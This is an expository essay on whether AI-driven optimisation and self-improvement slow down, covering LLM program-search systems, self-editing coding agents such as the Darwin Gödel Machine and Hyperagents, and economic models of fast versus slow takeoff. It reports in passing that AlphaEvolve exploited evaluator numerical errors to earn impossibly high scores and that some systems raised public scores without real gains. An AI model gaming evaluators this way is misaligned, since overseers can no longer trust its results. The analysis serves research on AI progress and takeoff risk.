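Yan and colleagues built PACEvolve, which keeps general ideas separate from the experiments that test them. It summarises the results for each idea and drops the least promising ideas from the prompt. It also keeps a permanent record of failures to help it avoid repeating them.

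It also watches for stagnation by measuring what fraction of the remaining distance to a target each improvement removes. If the target is zero, cutting the error from 8 to 4 counts as 0.5, and so does cutting it from 0.08 to 0.04. This avoids mistaking smaller absolute gains near the target for a failing search. PACEvolve keeps a running average m of these fractions, updated at each step by

m(new) = β × m(old) + (1 − β) × R,

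where R is the latest fraction, or zero if nothing improved, and β is a constant below 1. With β = 0.9, for example, 22 steps without an improvement reduce the average to a tenth of its value. When it falls below a threshold, the search either borrows from another population or returns to an earlier state and forgets what came after. Yan and colleagues report better results than existing systems on tasks that included the oscillator equation and code for graphics processors.

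Asking for more varied suggestions has worked less well. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) argues that these searches get stuck on one underlying principle and keep varying the details. On a molecule-design task, the average best score rose from 4.028 to 4.048 (0.5%) when some proposals ignored earlier candidates, and to 4.108 (2%) when the system could search the web. Both gains are small, and the benefits of added variety differed between runs and between language models. The changes were in place from the start, so the experiment tested whether variety prevents stagnation, but not whether it can rescue a search that is already stuck.

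### Near the optimum, or just stuck?

A flat curve may mean that there is nothing better to find. Novikov and colleagues think this is likely for many of the problems on which AlphaEvolve only matched the record. If they are right, the search did not fail on those problems. It stopped improving because it had already found a best possible solution, as Langdon's search had once its programs solved the multiplexer.

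The second autocorrelation inequality is a clear case of a plateau well short of the optimum. The problem asks for the largest value of a certain ratio, which can't exceed 1. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.8892 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which follow the slope of the score. Georgiev and colleagues resumed their search, and after a few hours AlphaEvolve also found that gradient-based methods worked. Several hours later it reached 0.961. AlphaEvolve's second gain was about nine times as large as its first, so a levelling-off curve fitted to the early results would have badly underestimated the later one.

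On the uncertainty inequality, the way the problem was formulated limited progress. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling methods all reached 0.3521, which looks like an optimum. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a wider class of functions, and all three methods they tested reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. This gain was about 20 times the 0.0002 by which the original search had improved the previous record.

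In the 11-dimensional kissing number problem, ShinkaEvolve stopped at 402 spheres and the sampling methods at 438, although arrangements of 593 exist. The scores were low because the searches failed to find better arrangements, not because none existed. More money or better hints might have closed the gap.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested for this kind of shortfall more directly. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numerical settings, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. With just 24 evaluations per program, this equalled or beat the run's final score for 13 of the 15 programs they compared in this way. In the most extreme case, a run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886. Many of the language models' later edits had adjusted numbers, which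 Bayesian optimisation usually did at least as well with less computation.

Rising scores can also be misleading. On the contest problems, two of the four systems often produced programs whose public scores rose without a matching gain on hidden tests. In one early experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve found functions that earned impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical approximations.

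### What a stronger model changes

FunSearch did not benefit from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve does better as its models improve. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a much cheaper one on the first autocorrelation inequality, a relatively simple problem. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but each call cost so much less that doing many runs with it was the most economical way to beat the record.

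Georgiev and colleagues found that the ratio tends to be larger on harder problems. If it were always two, a better model would only halve the number of calls needed to reach each result. A search following a logarithm would gain a fixed head start and then slow down as before, and a bounded search would reach the same ceiling in half the calls. But on one of the harder problems, the construction of Nikodym sets, the cheap model never produced the most elaborate solutions. This is evidence that a stronger model can improve the later results of a search as well as the early ones, although it comes from a few problems and the researchers didn't run both models until each stopped improving.

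*Mutation Without Variation* supports this, since smaller models and those without reasoning abilities converged more strongly on a few structures. But Pelleriti and colleagues found that all five models they tested, ranging from one without reasoning to Claude Sonnet 4.6, re-added deleted code. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results by mixing in a cheaper model than by using only the strongest one, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas, though generally worse, added variety.

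The evaluator limits how good a result any model can reach. In the searches that stopped at 0.3521, the language models could change the programs but not the class of functions that counted as an answer. A stronger model might well have found the better formulation, but it could not have switched to it.

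## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve edits other programs but almost none of its own search procedure. Since 2025, researchers have built coding agents that edit their own code. A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and change code. An agent that gets better at coding may also get better at improving itself, and this feedback could offset a slowdown.

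Theorists had described ideal optimisers, including one that rewrites itself, long before anyone could build a working coding agent.

### Levin search and its constant

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Finding the factors of a large number can be hard, for example, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick. Levin search runs every possible program in parallel, giving a program of l bits about 1/2^l of the computing time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that if the best program has l bits and takes time t, including the check, the search takes at most about 2^l × t.

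The factor 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists treat it as a constant and call the search optimal. In practice, it can make the search far too slow to use. If the best program is 100 bits long, about twelve characters of text, and runs in one second, Levin search may take 10^30 seconds, or 4 × 10^22 years. Levin remarks in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) that the concept of an optimal search algorithm ignores constant factors "completely".

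The method also slows down. A program that is one bit longer gets half the computing time. If each improvement needs a program one bit longer than the last, the wait doubles every time, as it does on a fully random NK landscape.

Marcus Hutter reduced the factor to 5 in *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms*. But the factor holds only against programs whose correctness and speed his method can prove, and only on problems large enough to outweigh the time spent searching for proofs. Hutter also cites a theorem by Manuel Blum, which shows that some problems have no fastest program. There is an endless sequence of faster and faster ones, but no algorithm can generate it, so an optimiser may have no way of finding the improvements even when there are always more to find.

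### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its code and its goal. It searches for a proof that a rewrite would help it achieve the goal, and makes the rewrite as soon as it finds a proof.

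The proof must also show that switching now is better than continuing to look for alternatives. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck on a local optimum. It could accept a program that performs worse for a while, if it could prove that later gains would outweigh the loss.

The guarantee covers only what the machine can prove. Nobody knows how to prove, for example, that a new testing tool will help a coding agent, because this depends on how the language model responds to the tool. The proof searcher is also a variant of Levin's search, so the time it needs to find long proofs includes the same enormous constant factor. The machine keeps running its original code until it finds a proof, so it could fail to make even a first improvement.

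Schmidhuber argues in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. But engineers routinely find useful changes by testing them, without first proving that they help.

### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent that can run commands and view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats four steps.

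1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. **Diagnosis.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. **Self-editing.** The parent implements the proposal in its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

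An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the system regularly returns to weaker agents it has neglected.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on the Polyglot tasks used for selection. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original.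 The smaller gain is unsurprising, because luck usually accounts for part of the best score on a small set of tasks.

The best SWE-bench agent descended from one created in iteration 56 that had scored worse than its parent. The search was therefore still finding better agents in its last 24 iterations. It is unclear whether the gains were shrinking by then, because even the strongest agents attempted only 200 tasks. With that many tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so chance could easily hide a small late improvement or produce a false one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept finding better agents.

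### What self-editing contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran three altered versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so its children could become better at coding but never did the editing. Another kept no archive and always edited the latest working agent. A third always edited the best agent so far, as does SICA, a self-editing system by Robeyns and colleagues.

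| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before the search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The search gained 30 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot when the editor could improve, and 19 and 14 when the editor was frozen. Zhang and colleagues report that the frozen version improved early but its gains soon tapered off, so letting the editor improve seems to have postponed the slowdown.

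Part of the reason may be that better editors produce fewer broken children. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% with the frozen editor. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 working children instead of 26. This advantage would speed up a search without necessarily changing the shape of its progress curve.

The comparison used equal numbers of iterations, not equal budgets. The frozen version cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, and nobody knows what it would have reached with another $12,000. Removing the archive hurt performance more than freezing the editor did, because without an archive one bad edit became the starting point for all later ones.

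### How far the improvements transferred

The self-edits were mostly changes that a programmer might make. They let the agent view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, attempt a task several times, and have a language model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these changes also helped other language models.

| Agent evolved on | Tested with | Original agent | Evolved agent |
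|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, tested with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, tested with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench agent clearly transferred. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the Polyglot results as evidence of transfer, but gains of just over one point are too small to support this. The Polyglot agent may mainly have corrected weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have.

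Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. Evolving the agent on SWE-bench raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, but evolving it on Polyglot raised its SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. An agent evolved only on Python tasks did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on tasks in all of them.

### What the agents could not change

The language models stayed the same throughout, so the agents could only make better use of abilities the models already had. Some of the gain came from using the models more, since the better agents generally cost more to run. The benchmark, the diagnosis step and the rules for choosing parents were fixed too. Like Eurisko, the system could rewrite only part of its search procedure.

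SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed, and OpenAI, which had selected its tasks to be solvable, no longer uses it. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

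Faulty tests can make an improvement curve flatten early, although this matters less for an agent scoring 50% than for later agents scoring near 80%. The model's familiarity with the tasks may have inflated the scores, but it shouldn't greatly affect the comparison between the full and frozen versions, because both used the same model.

### Good coders with poor descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) found that this is only weakly true. The measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA used to choose parents had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well an agent's descendants did.

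Their system therefore scores an agent by the combined test results of the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its three children pass 8 of 20 each, while agent B passes 10 and its children pass 13 each. A is the better coder, but the combined pass rate is 45% for A and its children and 61% for B and its children, so the system is more likely to edit B. This measure correlated with later success on the two benchmarks, with coefficients of 0.78 and 0.63.

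On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the system's best agent solved 56.7%, while the best agents from the two earlier methods solved 50.0% and 53.3%. Wang and colleagues report that it did so with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. The scores differ by only two to four tasks, so the reduction in computation is more impressive. But that reduction came from a better rule for choosing parents, which the researchers designed and the agents could not edit.

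*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) improved the diagnosis step instead. Its agents can compare their own attempts at two tasks, or a failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. The second kind of comparison resembles crossover, except that the agent borrows an approach and writes its own code for it. With the small language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and only 24 self-edits, the share of Polyglot tasks solved rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of edits and tests.

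The size of this advantage is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues removed the comparisons between agents, the score fell to 74.6%, below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. This suggests that scores vary considerably between runs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few.

They also offer a simple model of self-improvement that resembles OneMax. An agent is a string of L bits, of which d are wrong, and it solves a task only if all k bits that the task depends on are right, which has probability ((L − d)/L)^k. Suppose L is 100 and k is 4. An agent with ten wrong bits fails 34% of tasks, so it finds a failure to learn from after about three attempts. An agent with one wrong bit fails only 4%, so it needs about 25 attempts. Better diagnosis makes each failure more useful but no more common, so this search slows down too.

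### Editing the editor

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the system rewrite its whole procedure for proposing and making improvements. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, one that performs tasks and one that edits both parts. The first editor was given little more instruction than to modify any part of the code.

In coding, this extra freedom didn't help. After 80 iterations, the hyperagents solved 34% of the Polyglot selection tasks, compared with 38% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The hyperagents did better on tasks where skill at the task doesn't make an agent better at editing code, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, or writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. Each version had five runs of 100 iterations.

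| Version | Paper decisions (median) | Robot rewards (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen editor | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the version with a frozen editor, but not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine after people had adapted it to each task. The scores of zero are misleading. The original agent failed on the papers because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in the right format would be correct about half the time, so fixing the format could account for most of the rise to 0.710.

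The clearest test of whether the editor itself had improved used a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues froze editors that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks, then gave each 50 attempts to improve an agent. The median gain was 0.630, compared with zero for the original editor, which was also frozen. The benefit came almost entirely from the evolved editor, since transferring it alone gave a gain of 0.620, while transferring only the evolved task-performing part gave 0.100.

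For example, the evolved editors had started recording scores and keeping notes on what had worked. One editor noted that an earlier version had judged papers too harshly and that a later correction had gone too far. PACEvolve's designers had to build such a memory themselves, whereas the hyperagents added it without specific instructions.

### Rising returns or a head start

So there is evidence that an optimiser can edit itself and then improve agents faster than a frozen copy of its original version. This comes closer to meeting Mottram's challenge than Eurisko did, because Lenat didn't compare Eurisko with a frozen copy. But a single improvement in search speed doesn't show that the search would keep getting faster.

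Zhang and colleagues also ran the complete system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, letting the editors keep changing. It reached a median of 0.640 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original agent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved editors had a large advantage over the original one when both were frozen, but the system that started from the original agent had nearly caught up by the end of these longer runs.

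The gains also seem to have slowed sharply. The frozen evolved editors had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations, so another 150 iterations and the ability to keep editing themselves appear to have added almost nothing. When the search started from a human-written grading program that scored 0.670, it reached 0.700 after 200 iterations. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains become harder at higher scores, which may explain some of the slowdown.

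The returns rose at first. The original editor could hardly improve anything, yet a system that began with it eventually reached 0.610, so its editors must have become more effective. But they started from an extremely low level, and much of the early gain may again have come from fixing the answer format. After that, the results look more like a head start followed by a slowdown than steadily rising returns. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

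The published test of frozen editors compares only the original editor and one evolved editor from each run. Testing editors from several stages of a single run could give a clearer answer. If editors improved more between iterations 50 and 100 than over the first 50 iterations, that would be evidence of acceleration.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents as "fully open-ended", but their language models, tasks and scoring rules are fixed, as are the rules for choosing parents in the main experiments. Any of these could cause the levelling off, but the language model is probably the most important. The agent that reached 50% on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without further self-editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the code that trains their own model, but they did not try this because the training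 takes so much computation.

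## What slowing search implies for fast and slow takeoff

Almost every search described so far eventually slowed down. That alone doesn't settle how a self-improving AI would behave, because in most of these searches, finding better candidates didn't speed up the search itself. The case for a fast takeoff depends on improvements speeding up the search for further improvements, and a small model shows how strong this feedback has to be.

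### Two exponents

Suppose performance, w, follows the power law w = (1 + bE)^a, where E is cumulative search effort. An ordinary optimiser supplies effort at a constant rate. A system that does its own research supplies more effort as it improves, at a rate of w^f in this model. If f is 0, a better system searches no faster, and if f is 1, a system twice as good searches twice as fast.

Each unit of effort raises performance by ab·w^(1 − 1/a). Multiplying this by the rate at which effort arrives gives

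dw/dt = ab·w^(1 − 1/a + f).

Growth is exponential if the exponent on the right is exactly 1, which means af = 1. If af is above 1, growth is explosive, meaning that it outpaces any exponential. The formula then reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must stop being accurate before that date. If af is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Each doubling of w needs 2^(1/a) times as much effort as the one before, but the search has also become 2^f times as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/a − f) times as long as the last.

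| a | Without feedback (f = 0) | With proportional feedback (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as long | 512 times as long |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

The returns parameter r is the number of times performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Once effort is large, r equals a in this model, so with f = 1 growth is explosive if r is above 1. *Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same threshold by sorting improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of an AI's software. If each tier is twice as hard as the one before, the doubling time stays constant.

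With f = 1, the percentage growth rate equals the gain per unit of effort. If that gain keeps falling, as Mottram observed, the growth rate falls too. His argument against explosive growth is sound, but only on a scale where twice the score means twice the search speed. Nobody plots genetic algorithms on such a scale. On any other scale, a curve can flatten just as sharply and still lead to explosive growth. With a = 0.5 and f = 3, for example, gains per unit of effort shrink steadily, but af is 1.5, so growth is explosive. Changing the scale changes a and f but not their product.

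Logarithmic returns defeat feedback of this kind however large f is. If w = c ln(1 + bE), then

dw/dt = bc·w^f·e^(−w/c),

and the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of w can grow. The turning point comes at w = cf. With c = 1 and f = 10, progress accelerates until w reaches 10 and slows from then on, so the early part of the curve would look like the start of an explosion. To overcome a logarithm, search speed would have to grow exponentially with w.

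A ceiling on ability also limits how fast the search can become, so feedback of any strength only brings the system to that ceiling sooner. But the ceiling could be far above human ability, and would then matter little during a takeoff.

The power law fitted to the fitness of Lenski's bacteria, for example, has an exponent of 1/10.4, so r is about 0.1. Feedback hardly matters when r is this low. In the model, the bacteria's fitness at generation 50,000 would have been 1.78 instead of 1.70 if fitter bacteria had evolved proportionally faster.

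We can't infer anything about AI from this figure, though, because we have no reason to equate a doubling of fitness in a flask of glucose with a doubling of intelligence. A fitter bacterium also doesn't produce better mutations or choose among them more wisely. If anything, higher fitness slightly slows further improvement, since fitter populations leave selection less time to act each day.

### Explosive growth need not be fast

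A fast takeoff takes days to months, and the value of af doesn't determine whether a takeoff is that quick. If a = 1.2 and f = 1, growth is explosive, but if the first doubling takes ten years, the second takes about nine, and ten doublings take more than sixty years in total.

A takeoff can also be fast even though growth slows throughout. Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months with human researchers, and automation suddenly makes research 30 times as fast. With a = 0.8 and f = 1, the first doubling takes about six days, and each later doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take only about five months.

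So falling returns don't rule out a fast takeoff if automation gives research a large enough initial boost. *Why AI may not foom* describes an AI that matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, and therefore adds one year's worth of progress per year. Its software would take more than 50 years to double in quality. This estimate includes no initial boost, because it assumes that the AI works only as fast as the people it replaces. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that companies could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today.

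### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The 1998 exchange *Re: Human AI to superhuman* briefly covers both sides of this dispute. In the surviving post, dated 8 September, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that taking the easy improvements first offsets the advantage of being smarter. In the model's terms, this puts af close to 1, which gives steady exponential growth like that of an economy.

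Hanson also concluded from past growth that the whole world economy improves together, rather than any one creature improving by itself, and that most growth comes from many small improvements because big easy ones are rare. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long series of big easy improvements when nothing else had.

Yudkowsky rejected comparisons with anything that does not improve itself. He expected progress to come in sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, because each gain in intelligence either makes the system efficient enough to sustain further gains or does not. He also expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting code before the first big jump.

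The model supports the idea of a threshold but not the sharp jump. If a = 1 and f = 0.95, the tenth doubling takes 37% longer than the first, while with f = 1.05 it takes 27% less time. An observer might need many doublings to tell the two cases apart. Yudkowsky later compared the threshold to a nuclear pile, where raising the number of new fissions per fission from 0.9994 to 1.0006 makes the reaction grow instead of dying out. But, as *Why AI may not foom* points out, the comparison gives little idea of the time scale. Neutron activity in Enrico Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, while a cycle of AI development could take months.

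In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky explained more fully why evolution is a poor guide. Natural selection built better and better brains, but they did not improve mutation or selection, so f was close to zero for almost all of evolution's history. He added that evolution showed no visible diminishing returns on the way to humans. Human brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, yet people can make things far beyond a chimpanzee's ability.

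The first point is a strong objection to using biological growth curves as forecasts, but the second is weaker. *Why AI may not foom* lists several things that evolution could improve together, including brain size, the density of neurons and the connections between them, and notes that their effects may multiply. An AI that can change only its software has fewer things to improve.

Yudkowsky took Eurisko as a real case of feedback that was too weak. Its improvements to its heuristics did not lead to enough further improvements, so it stalled. In the model, that means f above 0 but af below 1. This reading is plausible, but Lenat published no improvement curve to check it against, and he selected heuristics himself each night, which makes it hard to tell how much feedback the program had. Hall's answer, that failures below a threshold are no evidence about what lies above it, also assumes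 that Eurisko was below the threshold.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He says that good ideas get harder to find and that growth tends to run into bottlenecks and physical limits. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs far better evidence than its supporters have given.

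The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, transistor counts doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. So r can stay well above 1 even as ideas get much harder to find. For the US economy as a whole, however, they found an r of about 0.32.

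The high figure for chips doesn't imply an explosion either. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip made chip research much less than twice as fast, so f was small.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. In computer chess, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in playing strength. If intelligence rises as the logarithm of resources, power-law feedback can't produce an explosion. However, this conclusion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A gain of 400 points on the usual chess rating scale multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Neither scale measures how much faster a better system would do research. Thorstad's opponents need an estimate of that speedup, so his point about the burden of proof still holds.

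### Estimates of r for software

The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure r in several kinds of software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard model from the economics of growth,

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, and E here is current research effort rather than the cumulative total. The exponent β measures how quickly further improvements get harder, λ measures how much it helps to have more people working at once, and θ sets the scale. The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, and growth is explosive if r is above 1.

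Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test every proposed change, so the number of tests is a measure of their effort. They also estimate how much each accepted change raises the program's rating, and Epoch AI converts this into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. From these data, Epoch AI estimates r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, or a 95% range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

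Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four, but not significantly so. Each estimate rests on a single average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field. Some of the data measure the wrong kind of efficiency, such as how many examples a system needs, whereas the model requires data on how much computation it takes to run.

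For language models, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halves about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model has halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of the drop. They use a halving time of 6 months for both and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, so r is probably above 1. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

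The range is wide because r depends on two uncertain growth rates. During steady growth, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of how fast algorithms for language models have improved in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and assume that research effort has tripled every year. The table combines each estimate with that assumption.

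| Estimate | Yearly growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These five figures do not all measure the same quantity, because some cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. But published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold even before accounting for uncertainty about research effort.

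### Experiments need computing power

All these comparisons cover a period when the numbers of researchers and computers both grew. If automation multiplies the researchers but not the computers, the extra researchers may have to wait to run their experiments. Epoch AI warns that its simple model overstates the case for explosive growth if experiments matter and software progress doesn't greatly reduce the computing power they need.

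Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows how to calculate the effect of such bottlenecks. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and assumes that doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing less of another. If AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost and people do the rest, then in the strictest version of the model a laboratory with a fixed budget can progress at most ten times as fast as with people alone. If the tasks can partly substitute for one another, the limit might be 100 times.

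Jones also finds that a 1% rise in machine productivity speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. That share therefore corresponds to f. If machines account for 30% of spending, growth is explosive only if a is above 3.3. The share rises as machines take over more tasks, but it falls when they only get better at the tasks they already do, because more of the budget then goes to the work that still needs people.

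Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If AI replaced those researchers and computing power for experiments stayed fixed, f might start at about a third. The threshold for r would then be about 3, which is higher than most published estimates of r.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments that the same computers could run, experiments would not limit the feedback. Similarly, they answer the worry that each new generation takes months to train by saying that training runs could also get shorter.

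Whether this works depends on which experiments matter. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved most for the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the risk with an extreme formula, in which A is algorithmic efficiency, T is computing power for training, and capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100, and further gains in A add nothing. They also mention a more favourable explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because runs were getting larger, and might have found others if computing power had been fixed. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

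### A calibration for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- **The return to research**, which is r. They set it at 1.
- **The response of capabilities to better algorithms.** They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points for each doubling of efficiency, or 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of e (about 2.7).
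- **The increase in research effort per index point.** There is almost no direct evidence for this number.

With the first two values, the third must be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. The index rises only as the logarithm of efficiency. This doesn't stop the feedback, because in the model each point raises research effort by a fixed percentage, so search speed grows exponentially with the index.

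To roughly estimate the third number, they compare two of Anthropic's language models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that using a more recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers is then 0.56, so the feedback exists but is too weak to sustain itself. In the small model, with a = 1 and f = 0.56, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last if outside inputs stopped growing.

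The conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers that they cite found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point. But if algorithms have improved tenfold a year, as Ho (2026) estimates, the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. That estimate is also an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. In a note published by the non-profit research organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

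The paper also explains how an acceleration could begin and then fade. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needs almost no computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. Or AI might get much better at tasks that are easy to check, such as speeding up code, without learning to find the new ideas that would make it more capable in general. Progress could then look explosive on the measures researchers track most closely but have little effect on the economy.

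### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, it at least does large pieces under close direction. It doesn't work entirely on its own in any of the areas measured.

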